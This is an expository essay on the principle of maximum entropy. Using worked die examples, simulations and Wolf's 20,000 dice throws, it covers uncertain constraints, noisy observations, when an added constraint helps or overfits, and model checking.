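Here g(x) is a residual, the amount by which outcome x misses what a theory predicts, and σ sets the tolerance. If σ is very large, the prior favours only high entropy. If σ is small, the prior gives very little probability to candidate distributions whose outcomes often miss the prediction. Up to a constant factor, the prior equals exp(−D(q‖q̂)), where q̂(x) ∝ exp(−g(x)²/σ²) is the maximum entropy distribution for that tolerance. For N observations with frequencies f, the likelihood contributes a factor of exp(−N D(f‖q)).

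This prior doesn't confine q to the curve of maximum entropy solutions, so detailed data can move q off it. If there is no theory about the three-faced die and fifty throws produce 25 ones and 25 threes, the probability of a two drops to about 0.02. Cheeseman and Stutz's method, which uses only the average of 2, leaves it near a third.

The tolerance limits the expected squared residual of single outcomes, though it is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of a measured average. This suits linear regression, one of Foley and Scharfenaker's examples, in which the residual is the distance of a data point from a line. An exact constraint would require every point to lie on the line, whereas a tolerance leads to normally distributed errors around it. Limiting single residuals doesn't suit a die. If we took the residual to be the number of spots minus 2.3, the prior would penalise every face, because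 none has exactly 2.3 spots. As σ shrank, q̂ would put nearly all the probability on the closest face, and the expected value would approach 2.

When the value of a constraint is unknown, Foley and Scharfenaker give it a prior too and estimate it from the data. Their example is Adam Smith's theory that capital leaves industries with low profit rates and crowds into those with high ones, which evens out the rates. The theory implies a limit on a difference between the expected profit rates of firms entering an industry and firms leaving it. Economists can't observe this limit directly, but they can estimate the corresponding multiplier from the profit rates in firms' balance sheets. This is close to Caticha's type B, where we know that a feature matters but don't know its expected value.

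The full calculation requires integrating over every possible q, which is usually feasible only numerically. Foley and Scharfenaker therefore replace q with q̂, an approximation they consider good when the system is "close to statistical equilibrium". For a die, the approximation needs a separate argument because their prior is quite flat. With no constraint, the prior density at (1/2, 0, 1/2) is two thirds of the density at a fair die. Multiplying the entropy by a large number, as in Porta Mana's prior, would make the peak much sharper. After the approximation, the data determine only which maximum entropy distribution is chosen, so the estimate is back on the curve.

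### Outcomes seen through a noisy observer

More throws reduce the uncertainty of an average, but they don't necessarily help if the observer misreads the outcomes. Bogert (2022), in *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data*, gives the example of modelling the words in a voice recording. The recording contains only sounds, and speakers with different accents pronounce the same word differently, so we can't calculate the sample average of any feature of the words. Bogert's method, uncertain maximum entropy, assumes that we know the probability of each signal given each outcome.

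Bogert and Kothe (2023), in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, illustrate it with three outcomes and two signals. The first signal follows the three outcomes with probabilities of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.95, and it makes up 90 percent of all signals. Since 0.95 − 0.4p₂ must equal 0.9, the second outcome has a probability of 0.125. The signals cannot tell us how to divide the other 0.875. But the only feature in the model separates the first outcome from the other two, so any maximum entropy distribution must treat those two alike. Only one distribution meets both conditions:

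(0.75, 0.125, 0.125).

Dealing with the conditions one at a time leads to a contradiction. Maximising entropy given the signals alone yields (0.4375, 0.125, 0.4375). If we then take 0.4375 as the expected value of the feature and maximise again, we get (0.4375, 0.281, 0.281). Under these probabilities the first signal would appear 84 percent of the time, not the 90 percent we started with.

Bogert's algorithm alternates between the two conditions until they agree:

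1. Choose starting values for the multipliers at random.
2. Use Bayes' theorem and the current model to find the probability of each outcome given each signal. Average the features over these probabilities, weighting each signal by how often it appeared.
3. Maximise entropy with these averages as the expected values, which gives new multipliers.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the multipliers stop changing.

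In the example, if we start from equal probabilities, the first outcome's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.358, then to 0.383, and continues slowly towards 0.75.

Bogert and Kothe argue that the solution is always unique. Their proof assumes that the maximum entropy distributions for a given set of features form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also a maximum entropy distribution. This is true in their example but false when the feature is the number of spots on a die. An equal mixture of (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) and its mirror image (0.495, 0.310, 0.195) is (0.345, 0.310, 0.345). This mixture has an expected value of 2, but the maximum entropy distribution with that expected value assigns 1/3 to each face.

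The solution also need not be unique. If an observer can tell only whether the die showed a two, and reports a two 31 percent of the time, both mirror-image dice fit the reports and have the same entropy. When the algorithm starts from equal probabilities, it estimates the expected value as 2 and gets stuck at a fair die, even though a fair die would show a two a third of the time. A random start avoids this, but chance then determines which of the two dice the algorithm returns. In earlier notes, Bogert was more careful and claimed only a local maximum of the likelihood.

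The noisy observer can also be a program that classifies images. Bogert suggests testing the classifier on labelled examples and using its error rates as the signal probabilities. Some classifiers report probabilities instead of a single label, but these partly reflect how common each label was in training. Suppose a program trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs gives a photograph a 0.8 probability of showing a cat. If one in ten of the animals we are now photographing is a cat, the corrected probability is about 0.31. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities would bias the expected values, and collecting more photographs would not remove the bias.

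Bogert and Kothe tested uncertain maximum entropy on random problems with ten outcomes, one to nine features and two to ten signals. They measured error as the KL divergence between the estimated and true distributions. They first supplied the exact probabilities of the signals. Excluding problems in which the signals revealed the outcomes perfectly, about 57 percent of runs recovered the true distribution almost exactly, with a divergence of at most 10⁻⁷. Most runs with fewer than six kinds of signal did much worse. The method had a lower average error than the two-step shortcut for every number of features, and with fewer than six features its median error was many orders of magnitude smaller. Adding a second noisy observer improved the results further. In all these tests the method was given the correct features and the observer's correct error rates, so the tests included noise but no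 approximation error.

With a finite number of signals, their observed frequencies are uncertain as well. Bogert and Kothe then relax the constraint, letting the model's signal probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by up to an amount that depends on the sample size, and choose the distribution with the greatest entropy within that limit. With fewer than about a dozen signals, the resulting distribution was nearly uniform. With somewhat more, the method did no better than the shortcut, to which they had added a penalty on large multipliers. It did better only in large samples, and in one typical case it still had room to improve after ten million signals.

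The results were also sensitive to the width of the limit. In one set of problems, tightening it from the 1 percent to the 10 percent level of a chi-squared test reduced the average divergence from 2.78 to 1.91, but raised the share of runs in which no distribution satisfied the constraints from 0.8 to 3.4 percent.

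## Simulated small samples: when another constraint makes the estimate worse

In *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, the LessWrong discussion of Uffink's papers mentioned earlier, commenters argued about whether maximum entropy can overfit. One complained that the method "does not contain any intrinsic method to prevent overfitting". Someone who measures thousands of statistics on a few hundred observations and uses them all as constraints will get a complicated distribution that fits chance features of the sample. A defender replied that maximum entropy is "exactly the non-overfitting principle", because the result contains only the information the user put in. On this view, entering a thousand sample averages as if they were true expected values means entering false information. A third participant asked what overfitting could mean when a distribution only represents a state of knowledge.

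The critic and the defender have different inputs in mind. *On Tsallis Entropy Bias and Generalized Maximum Entropy Models* (Hou, Yan and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes constraints that are certain, because they come from reliable prior knowledge, from constraints that are uncertain, because they come from a sample. The certain constraints are safe, but there are usually too few of them, so a model that uses only those underfits, while one that uses many tight uncertain constraints overfits. The answer to the third participant's question is that, whatever a distribution represents, someone who uses it to predict new outcomes loses more on average the further it is from the truth. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the truth and can measure that loss.

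### The price of a measured constraint

Let p be the true distribution, p* the maximum entropy distribution with the features' true expected values, and p̂ the one with their sample averages. Della Pietra and colleagues' identity splits the loss into approximation error and estimation error:

D(p‖p̂) = D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖p̂).

It holds because log(p*/p̂) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, whose expected values are the same under p and p*. Averaging it under either distribution therefore gives D(p*‖p̂). Zhu, Wu and Mumford (1997), in *Minimax Entropy Principle and Its Application to Texture Modeling*, apply the identity to models of image textures. They combine it with a fact that also follows from Strimmer's proof, that the approximation error is a difference between two entropies:

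D(p‖p*) = H(p*) − H(p).

This confirms what the defender said. If the constraints use the true expected values, there is no estimation error, and an extra constraint can lower H(p*) but never raise it.

With sample averages there is a cost. Write F for the true expected values and f̄ for the averages over N independent observations. When the two are close,

D(p*‖p̂) ≈ ½ (f̄ − F)ᵀ C*⁻¹ (f̄ − F),

where C* is the covariance matrix of the features under p*. For a single feature, this is the squared error of the sample average divided by twice the feature's variance. The squared error is itself 1/N times the variance, on average, so the variance cancels and the cost is 1/(2N) nats, whatever the feature is.

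The cancellation requires the feature to have the same variance under p and p*. In general, with C for the covariance matrix under the true distribution,

average D(p*‖p̂) ≈ tr(C*⁻¹C) / (2N),

where tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is right, C equals C*, the trace is the number of constraints k, and the cost is k/(2N). Sheena (2021), in *MLE convergence speed to information projection of exponential family*, derives both formulas and a correction for smaller samples.

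A wrong model can make the estimation error larger or smaller. In one example, the dice have three faces and an expected value of 2.3, and the model's only feature is the number of spots. The variance under p* is 0.60. A die that never shows a two has a variance of 0.91, so its estimation error is about 1.5/(2N). A die that never shows a one has a variance of 0.21, so its estimation error is about 0.35/(2N). But this second die is no easier to model, because its approximation error is 0.42 nats however many throws we record. Sheena also warns that a small estimation error does not guarantee a small total error.

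The increase can be larger when there are many features. In *How biased are maximum entropy models?*, Macke, Murray and Latham fitted the averages and pairwise correlations of 15 on-off variables to data that also had more complex dependencies. The trace was 2.3 times the number of constraints when the correlations were 0.1, and 6.8 times when they were 0.5.

### When is another constraint worth adding?

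If the model is close to right, the average total loss is about

H(p*) − H(p) + k/(2N).

Another constraint adds about 1/(2N) to the last term, so it improves the estimate only if it lowers the entropy of p* by more than that. With 15 observations the threshold is 0.033 nats, and with 1,000 it is 0.0005 nats.

The novelty-store die, with probabilities (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), has an entropy of 1.040 nats. A model that uses only its average of 2 gives each face a probability of 1/3, with an entropy of 1.099 nats. Adding the frequency of twos as a second constraint would remove this gap of 0.059 nats, which is larger than 1/(2N) when there are at least nine throws. For a die whose true probabilities are 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495, the average alone already gives the right probabilities, so the second constraint never helps.

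However, the rule is too optimistic about nine throws. Nine throws of the novelty die miss at least one face 15 percent of the time. The model with two constraints reproduces the sample frequencies, so it gives a missing face zero probability and its loss is infinite. This can happen in a run of any length, so strictly speaking the average loss is always infinite. The formula describes ordinary samples, and it is useful once samples that miss a face are too rare to matter.

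In practice H(p*) is unknown and has to be estimated by the entropy of the fitted p̂, which tends to be too low. Entropy is a concave function of the expected values, so random errors in the sample averages lower it on average. In *Estimation Bias in Maximum Entropy Models*, Macke, Murray and Latham (2013) calculate that this reduction is again approximately tr(C*⁻¹C)/(2N). In simulations with ten on-off variables, this approximation was close from about 30 samples and almost exact above 500.

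Hou and colleagues prove an exact version for another measure of spread, 1 − Σp², the Tsallis entropy with q = 2. Calculated from the frequencies in a sample of N throws, this measure averages (N − 1)/N times its true value. With ten throws, a die therefore looks 10 percent less spread out on average than it is, whatever its probabilities.

Even a worthless constraint therefore lowers the fitted entropy by about 1/(2N). A constraint is worth adding only if it lowers the entropy by more than about 1/N, the sum of this illusory gain and the real loss in accuracy. Zhu and his co-authors reach this rule in the form of Akaike's information criterion, a standard penalty on the number of parameters in a model. Their program starts with an image of pure noise and adds one texture filter at a time, each time choosing the filter whose gain most exceeds its loss. The gain measures how badly the current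 model reproduces the filter's statistics, and the loss measures how uncertain those statistics are.

As samples grow, the threshold falls and more features are worth including. Barron and Sheu (1991), in *Approximation of Density Functions by Sequences of Exponential Families*, studied features such as polynomials and trigonometric functions and showed how fast the total divergence shrinks for smooth distributions.

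One way to judge whether p̂ is close enough to p* for practical purposes is to ask how hard they are to tell apart. Suppose someone who knows both distributions sees one outcome, equally likely to come from either, and has to guess which. By Sheena's calculation, if the divergence is 0.02 nats or less, the guess will be wrong at least 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Setting k/(2N) to 0.02 gives 25 observations per constraint. Raising the minimum error rate to 49 percent requires 625 per constraint.

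### Sixty outcomes and a few dozen samples

Allahverdyan and Martirosyan (2020), in *Maximum Entropy competes with Maximum Likelihood*, tested the maximum entropy method with fewer observations than possible outcomes, where it should be most vulnerable. They compared two estimates, one constrained only by the sample mean and the other also by the sample's average square. For each setting, they drew 100 true distributions at random over outcomes numbered from 1 to 60, took 100 samples from each, and averaged the KL divergence of the estimate from the truth. I will call this average the score; lower is better.

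Allahverdyan and Martirosyan call an estimate "meaningless" if it scores worse than the uniform guess, which assigns every outcome a probability of 1/60 regardless of the data.

The true distributions came from a Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to the product of the 60 probabilities, each raised to the power α − 1. Setting α = 1 makes all sets of probabilities equally likely. With α = 2, the distributions are fairly even, and their typical entropy equals that of 48 equally likely outcomes. With α = 0.1, a few outcomes have most of the probability, and the typical entropy equals that of about ten equally likely outcomes.

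For these priors we can work out roughly what a constraint is worth. The true expected value of a feature varies from one distribution to the next, around its value under the uniform guess. The variance of that shift is the feature's variance under the uniform guess divided by 60α + 1. A small shift lowers the maximum entropy by the squared shift over twice the feature's variance, so the average gain from a constraint is about

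1 / (2(60α + 1)).

Estimating a constraint from N samples adds an error of about 1/(2N), so the constraint starts to help when N exceeds 60α + 1, which is 121 for α = 2 and 7 for α = 0.1. The table compares the simulated scores with this approximation.

| Prior | Samples | Mean only, simulated | Mean only, formula | Mean and square, simulated | Mean and square, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
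| α = 2 | 15 | 0.259 | 0.255 | 0.301 | 0.284 |
| α = 2 | 25 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.260 | 0.257 |
| α = 2 | 35 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.246 |
| α = 0.1 | 7 | 1.848 | 1.798 | 32.24 | 1.798 |
| α = 0.1 | 15 | 1.770 | 1.760 | 2.164 | 1.722 |
| α = 0.1 | 25 | 1.753 | 1.746 | 1.717 | 1.695 |

For α = 2, the uniform guess scores 0.225, better than either estimate at every sample size in the table. Constraining the mean improves the score by only about 0.004 nats, because the true mean is nearly always close to 30.5, its value under the uniform guess. The error from measuring the mean with 35 samples worsens the score by 0.014. The Bayesian estimate, however, which adds α to the count of each outcome before converting the counts to frequencies, scores 0.177 with 35 samples and beats the uniform guess even with one.

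For α = 0.1, the uniform guess scores 1.798. Constraining only the mean does worse than this with seven samples and better with nine or more, close to the predicted threshold of seven. But the gain is tiny. With 15 samples the score is 1.770, against 0.606 for the Bayesian estimate. The true distribution consists of a few tall spikes at random places, and constraining the mean gives a distribution that rises or falls steadily from 1 to 60, which can't reproduce them, so nearly all of the 1.770 is approximation error.

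The scores for α = 0.1 are also less precise than the three digits Allahverdyan and Martirosyan claim. The score of the estimate that uses only the mean rises from 1.700 with 45 samples to 1.756 with 55, although more data should lower it. Spiky distributions differ greatly from one another, and 100 of them are too few to average out the differences. Comparisons between the two estimates at the same sample size are probably more reliable.

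### Why the second constraint fails so badly

According to the formula, constraining the average square should also start to help at about seven samples. In the simulations, it helped only with 25 or more. With 15 samples it made the estimate much worse, raising the score from 1.770 to 2.164. With 11, 9 and 7 samples, the scores with both constraints were 4.946, 11.63 and 32.24.

The second constraint can make the estimate worse because the fit to both constraints is usually a bell curve whose width depends on the sample. Suppose seven observations cluster around 30 with a standard deviation of 3. The curve then gives the outcome 50 a probability of about exp(−24). If the true probability of that outcome is 0.1, it alone adds more than 2 nats to the divergence. With a standard deviation of 1, it would add about 20. Such clusters are common when α = 0.1, because a few outcomes dominate the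 sample. A fit to the mean alone falls off much more gently, because its log probability changes linearly with distance rather than quadratically.

In the worst case, all seven observations are the same number or fall on two neighbouring numbers. No finite multipliers can then match both averages, and the fit gives every other number a probability of zero. This happens in about one sample in 480, so the 10,000 simulated samples probably included about twenty with an infinite divergence. The reported 32.24 must depend partly on how the program handled them. With 15 observations, the worst case occurs in only about one sample in 17,000.

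Sheena's next term in the approximation shows the same weakness. When the constraints fix the frequency of every one of n outcomes, the estimation error is

(n − 1)/(2N) + (Σ 1/p_i − 1)/(12N²),

plus smaller terms. Rare outcomes make the sum very large. For ten throws of a three-faced die with one face that appears once in a thousand throws and two equally likely ones, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.84. When the correction is eight times the main term, neither is a reliable guide to the error.

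### Choosing between two features

When the number of constraints is fixed, the entropy difference also helps to choose between features. The estimation errors are similar, so the better feature is the one whose maximum entropy distribution has lower entropy. Zhu and colleagues call this the minimum entropy principle. They maximise entropy over the distributions that satisfy each set of constraints, then choose the set with the lowest maximum.

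Allahverdyan and Martirosyan noticed this pattern in their results. With α = 0.1 and 55 samples, they replaced the mean with the average square root of the outcome. The score rose from 1.756 to 1.758, and the average entropy of the fitted distribution rose from 4.006 to 4.008. They wrote that the theoretical origin of the relation was not yet clear, but the relation follows from the formula for approximation error. Both fits are scored against the same true distributions, so H(p) cancels in the comparison and the difference in score equals the difference in entropy.

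### Probabilities that rise or fall with the outcome

Maximum entropy did much better when an outcome's number helped predict its probability. In another set of simulations, the probabilities tended to rise almost linearly from outcome 1 to outcome 60 in half of the distributions and to fall in the other half. The uniform guess scored 0.212. The competing estimate added the same number to every count, and Allahverdyan and Martirosyan chose the number that gave the best score.

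| Samples | Mean only | Mean and square | Best smoothed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.065 | worse than mean only | 0.197 |
| 35 | 0.048 | worse than mean only | 0.180 |
| 45 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.172 |
| 85 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.145 |
| 241 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.087 |

The mean is now typically near 20 or 41, far from the uniform guess's 30.5, so constraining it to its true value lowers the entropy by about 0.17 nats. Estimating it from 15 samples adds an error of only about 0.03 nats. Unsmoothed frequencies would have 59 free numbers and a nominal estimation error of 59/30, or about 2 nats. The best smoothing avoids this by giving the data only about a tenth of the weight, which leaves the estimate close to the uniform guess.

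The score of the mean alone then barely improves, falling from 0.040 with 85 samples to 0.038 with 241. Subtracting 1/(2N) from the last figure leaves an approximation error of about 0.036, which more data won't remove. This is underfitting, because an exponential curve can't follow a nearly straight line. With both constraints, the same subtraction leaves about 0.020. Most of that comes from the random scatter of individual probabilities around the line, and even a Bayesian who knows the prior exactly scores 0.013 with 241 samples.

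We can use these two figures to predict when the second constraint should start to help. It lowers the approximation error by 0.016, which exceeds 1/(2N) when N is above about 31. In the simulations, it started to help between 35 and 45 samples. For the mean alone with 15 samples, the formula with the trace in place of k gives 0.064, close to the simulated score of 0.065. With three samples it gives about 0.17, but the simulated score was 0.268, which is worse than the uniform guess.

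Smoothed frequencies must eventually give the better estimate, because they converge to the true distribution and an estimate from a fixed set of constraints does not. But 59/(2N) falls below 0.036 only after about 800 samples, and below 0.020 only after about 1,500. Smoothing would reduce these numbers somewhat.

### How much of the credit belongs to entropy?

The comparison with smoothed frequencies is somewhat unfair because choosing the mean as the feature already uses knowledge of the simulated distributions. Their probabilities tend to rise or fall steadily, as the probabilities from a fit to the mean always do, while smoothing treats the 60 outcomes as unrelated labels.

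Allahverdyan and Martirosyan confirmed this by shuffling the numbers assigned to the outcomes. The estimates based on the mean became meaningless, even with more samples than outcomes. After a shuffle, the true mean differs from 30.5 only by chance, and knowing it improves the estimate by only about 0.003 nats. The error from estimating the mean from a sample outweighs that improvement until there are about 160 samples.

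A Bayesian who knows that the probabilities either rise or fall in this way does far better than maximum entropy, scoring 0.017 with 15 samples. A few observations are usually enough to tell which way the line slopes, and the prior specifies the rest of the pattern. But this advantage depends on having the right prior. A Bayesian who averages the rising and falling patterns into a single Dirichlet prior scores 0.209, hardly better than the uniform guess. Smoothing is also easy to get wrong. Adding 1 to each count, when the best choice was about 2.5, gives 0.214 and makes the estimate meaningless. Maximum entropy needs less prior knowledge than the full Bayesian calculation, but the user still has to know that the number attached to each outcome matters.

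This becomes awkward when outcomes have no natural numbers. Allahverdyan and Martirosyan tried the method on a poll from the 1988 American presidential election, in which 727 voters preferred Bush, 583 preferred Dukakis, and 137 preferred someone else or had no preference. They gave each answer its own sample frequency as its number, so that Bush became 0.502, Dukakis 0.403 and the rest 0.095. The average of these numbers over the sample is 0.42, and maximum entropy with that single constraint gives

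(0.535, 0.360, 0.105).

They conclude that this agrees with a Bayesian analysis in showing more support for Bush. It does, but it puts Bush's lead at 17.5 percentage points, compared with 10 in the poll. When they applied the method separately to 16 regions and combined the results, the lead was 14.9 points.

In simulations with three categories and all sets of probabilities equally likely, the method beat the uniform guess when it had more than 15 observations. But at the poll's size of 1,447, its loss was 0.014, against 0.00087 for the Bayesian estimate. Sampling error is negligible with so many voters, so most of the loss comes from using one constraint when two would determine all three probabilities. Adding the second constraint to the poll would lower the fitted entropy by 0.0041 nats, about six times the drop of 1/N needed to justify adding it.

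## Wolf's 20,000 dice throws: choosing constraints and testing them

The true probabilities of a real die are unknown, unlike those in a simulation, but enough throws can estimate them to within a fraction of a percentage point. The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf (1816–1893) threw a pair of dice 20,000 times, presumably to test probability theory. In 1978 Jaynes used the results for the white die to show how an analyst can find constraints when none are given.

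| Spots | Throws | Frequency | Maximum entropy fit with Jaynes's two constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 0.1623 | 0.1643 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 0.1725 | 0.1696 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 0.1449 | 0.1412 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 0.1421 | 0.1457 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 0.1818 | 0.1866 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 0.1966 | 0.1926 |

A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of 53. Wolf's die showed 599 more sixes than that, which is more than eleven standard deviations. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the overall misfit, is 271, compared with an average of 5 for a fair die. Rau, in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, puts the probability that a fair die would produce a misfit this large at about 10⁻⁵⁶.

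### Two imperfections in a cube of ivory

Jaynes asked what was most likely to be wrong with such a die. Its maker had hollowed out the spots, so the face with six spots had lost the most ivory and the face with one spot the least. This moves the centre of mass away from the six, which makes the six more likely to land on top. The loss of ivory is proportional to the number of spots, so Jaynes's first feature was

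f₁ = (number of spots) − 3.5.

The other likely fault was in the shape. Someone cutting a cube can easily make two of its dimensions equal, but the last cut tends to leave the third slightly different. A die that is too long in one direction lands less often on the two faces at its ends. Threes and fours, which are on opposite faces, were the rarest results, so Jaynes inferred that the 3–4 axis was the long one. His second feature was

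f₂ = 1 for one, two, five or six spots, and −2 for three or four.

Both features have an expected value of zero for a fair die. In Wolf's throws they averaged 0.0983 and 0.1393, which are about 8 and 14 standard errors from zero. Using these averages as constraints gives the probabilities in the last column of the table. The multipliers are 0.032 and 0.072, so each extra spot makes a face about 3 percent more probable, and being on one of the two shorter axes makes it about 24 percent more probable.

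With the first constraint alone, chi-squared falls from 271 to 199. Threes fall short of the fitted number by 375 and fours by 543, while the other four faces all exceed theirs. Adding the second constraint lowers chi-squared to 9.4. The axis constraint improves the fit more than the spots constraint does, since constraining f₂ alone would lower chi-squared to 72.

Jaynes considered maximum entropy most useful when it fails in this way. The pattern of errors suggests which physical influence is missing, so the analyst adds a constraint for it and tests again. Rau compares this to the search for new particles at colliders, where physicists also test physically motivated hypotheses against frequencies in a set of bins.

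### Three degrees of freedom or five?

Whether Jaynes could stop adding constraints when the statistic was 9.4 depends on the test's degrees of freedom. With five, the statistic would exceed 9.4 by chance about 9.5 percent of the time, so the model would pass at the usual 5 percent level. With three, it would do so only 2.5 percent of the time, so the model would fail.

Jaynes used five degrees of freedom in 1978. This would be correct if he had fixed the six probabilities before seeing the throws, but he had set two multipliers from the same data. The conventional rule subtracts one degree of freedom for each fitted number, which leaves three. By the following year Jaynes was uneasy about his "hastily concocted" argument for five, and wanted to know how much lower chi-squared would have been if he had chosen the multipliers to minimise it. It would have been lower by less than a thousandth.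 The maximum entropy multipliers had therefore brought chi-squared almost as low as it could go, so three is the right number, and the concentration theorem gives the same result.

Physics suggested that one axis of the die would be different, but Jaynes looked at the throws to see which. This selection does no harm here, although an analyst who picks the most striking of many patterns and then tests it as if it were the only one will find effects that aren't there. The second constraint lowered chi-squared by 190, which a useless feature would do by chance less than once in 10⁴² trials, so even a search through millions of features could not explain it. In another 20,000 throws of the same die, Jaynes would almost certainly have picked the same axis.

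The last 9.4 is harder to interpret. Rau takes it as a sign of another very small imperfection. Six probabilities that add up to one leave five adjustable numbers. For a nearly fair die, two of these describe the relative lengths of the three axes, and three describe how far the centre of mass is displaced along each axis. Jaynes used one number for the lengths and one for the displacement, since the hollowed spots fix its direction. His fit predicts 564 more sixes than ones, 338 more fives than twos and 91 more fours than threes. The actual differences were 686, 186 and −56. These discrepancies account for nearly all of the 9.4, so if the fit is missing an imperfection, it probably displaced the centre of mass in a slightly different direction, as a small cavity in the ivory could.

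### Is it Bayesian to test a model?

Jaynes was a committed Bayesian, but a chi-squared test is not obviously Bayesian. Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among hypotheses the analyst has already listed. If the only one listed is that the die is fair, its probability stays at one whatever the data. A chi-squared test can reject that hypothesis without naming another, by adding up the probabilities of results more extreme than the one observed, none of which occurred. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Shalizi grants that Jaynes was shrewd enough to see that models need testing. But he considers the tests inconsistent with Jaynes's Bayesian views, and says they do not justify maximum entropy as a general rule of inference.

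The statistician Andrew Gelman took almost the opposite lesson from a die example in Jaynes's book, in which a model built from first principles fails and Jaynes expands it. This way of working was normal in physics, but Gelman had seen very little of it in statistics, where researchers usually tested a hypothesis they never believed and hoped to reject it.

Gelman and Shalizi disagree less than this suggests, and they wrote an article together defending checks of Bayesian models. Gelman (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, lists the published replies. John Kruschke argues in his reply that such checks can and should be Bayesian themselves, and Richard Morey and two colleagues also defend model checking from a fully Bayesian perspective.

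Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, raised a different objection, which is that many alternatives could repair a failed model, so the data that refuted it don't by themselves justify the particular replacement someone thought of. Mayo (2013), in *Gelman's response to my comment on Jaynes*, was puzzled that people who criticise this step in significance testing seem to allow it in Bayesian model checking. Gelman replied that he uses checks to look for problems in a model he already wants to use, not to infer a model, and that he sometimes keeps the model even after finding a problem.

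Wolf's die supports Mayo's point. Another model keeps the long 3–4 axis but replaces the steady effect of the spots with a single difference between ones and sixes, leaving twos as likely as fives and threes as likely as fours. It also has two fitted numbers, and its chi-squared is 6.0, which chance would exceed 11 percent of the time. This model passes the test that Jaynes's model fails, although its physics is worse, because hollowed spots should affect the other faces too. Jaynes's test gives very strong evidence that the die is not fair and that the 3–4 axis is different. The evidence that the spots caused the rest of the bias is much weaker, and comes partly from knowing how people make dice.

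### Averaging over the possible dice

John Wentworth, in *Wolf's Dice*, analyses the same throws without a significance test. For each model he calculates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of getting exactly Wolf's six counts, averaged over the model's unknown parameters. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the factor by which the throws should change the odds between them.

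A fair die leaves nothing unknown, and gives the counts a probability of

20,000! / (3,246! 3,449! 2,897! 2,841! 3,635! 3,932!) × (1/6)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

The opposite extreme is a model in which every set of six probabilities is equally likely. All possible sets of counts are then equally probable, and each has a probability of

20,000! 5! / 20,005! ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰.

The second model is better by a factor of about 10⁵⁰, so even someone who had initially thought a fair die a thousand times more likely would have to abandon that view.

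Wentworth then tried models with Jaynes's imperfections. In each one, the unknown quantities have uniform priors.

| Model | Unknown quantities | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| The 3–4 axis differs from the other two | 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| All three axes differ | 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The 3–4 axis differs, and so do ones and sixes | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The same, and twos and fives also differ | 3 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
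| Every face has its own probability | 5 | 3.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The model in the last row can reproduce any frequencies, so it includes every other model in the table as a special case, and none of them can have a higher maximum likelihood. If its six probabilities equal Wolf's frequencies, the counts have a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹¹. But the marginal likelihood averages over all values of the six probabilities, including many that would almost never produce these counts, such as those of a die that nearly always shows a two. This averaging lowers the probability by a factor of about a billion.

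The third row shows the same penalty for a single quantity. Of the 14,262 throws that showed neither a three nor a four, 7,178 were ones or sixes and 7,084 were twos or fives. If the two pairs are equally likely, that exact split has a probability of 0.0049. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, all 14,263 possible splits have the same probability, 0.00007. The second assumption spreads the probability over thousands of uneven splits, so the nearly even split that occurred gets a probability about 70 times lower. The two models also have slightly different priors for threes and fours, which reduces the overall factor to about 50. Wentworth did not have to add a penalty for complexity, because the averaging already includes one.

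Letting ones and sixes differ captures a real effect and raises the marginal likelihood more than a trillionfold. Letting twos and fives differ as well lowers it by a factor of six. There were 186 more fives than twos, a difference of 2.2 standard deviations, which would be significant in a conventional test. If these last two models are equally probable beforehand, the simpler one has a posterior probability of about 86 percent.

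Wentworth guessed that a model in which the effect grows with the number of spots could do significantly better than either. Jaynes's two features give such a model. Its marginal likelihood is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, with uniform priors on the share of threes and fours and on the share of sixes among ones and sixes. This is a sixth of the marginal likelihood of Wentworth's best model, so the physically more natural model again does slightly worse.

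### How much the penalty depends on the prior

Under a uniform prior, a die that shows a six 90 percent of the time is as plausible as a fair one. One commenter on *Wolf's Dice* preferred a prior that favours nearly fair dice, since Wolf at least thought he had a normal pair. Wentworth says that the comparison between a fair die and an unrestricted one is not very sensitive to such changes. That is true when the ratio is 10⁵⁰, but the prior matters more in closer comparisons.

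Suppose we start out as confident that the die is fair as if we had already seen each face come up 50 times. Wentworth's best model is then about 30 times more probable than the unrestricted one, down from about 6,000 times. The model that lets twos and fives differ goes from six times less probable than the one that doesn't to 1.3 times more probable. Small differences like this one are likely under a nearly fair prior, so a model is penalized little for allowing them. The evidence for the 3–4 axis and the excess of sixes over ones holds under either prior, but the throws alone cannot establish whether fives are really more likely than twos.

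The same problem affects simpler rules for choosing constraints. For large samples, Rau (2010) approximates the Bayesian comparison in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system* with a rule of thumb that constraints should be added only if they lower chi-squared by much more than log N each. For 20,000 throws, log N is about 10. Jaynes's two constraints lower chi-squared by 131 each, while the three more needed to fit the data exactly lower it by only 3 each, so Rau keeps only Jaynes's two.

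But the full threshold is log(N/α), where α is the strength of the analyst's initial belief in a fair die, measured in throws. The rule of thumb, log N, sets α to 1. Rau also gives a way to estimate α from the data. He intends it for problems with many more adjustable numbers than a die's five, but for Wolf's die it gives an α of about 380. With that value, the odds in favour of stopping at two constraints fall from about 26,000:1 to less than 4:1.

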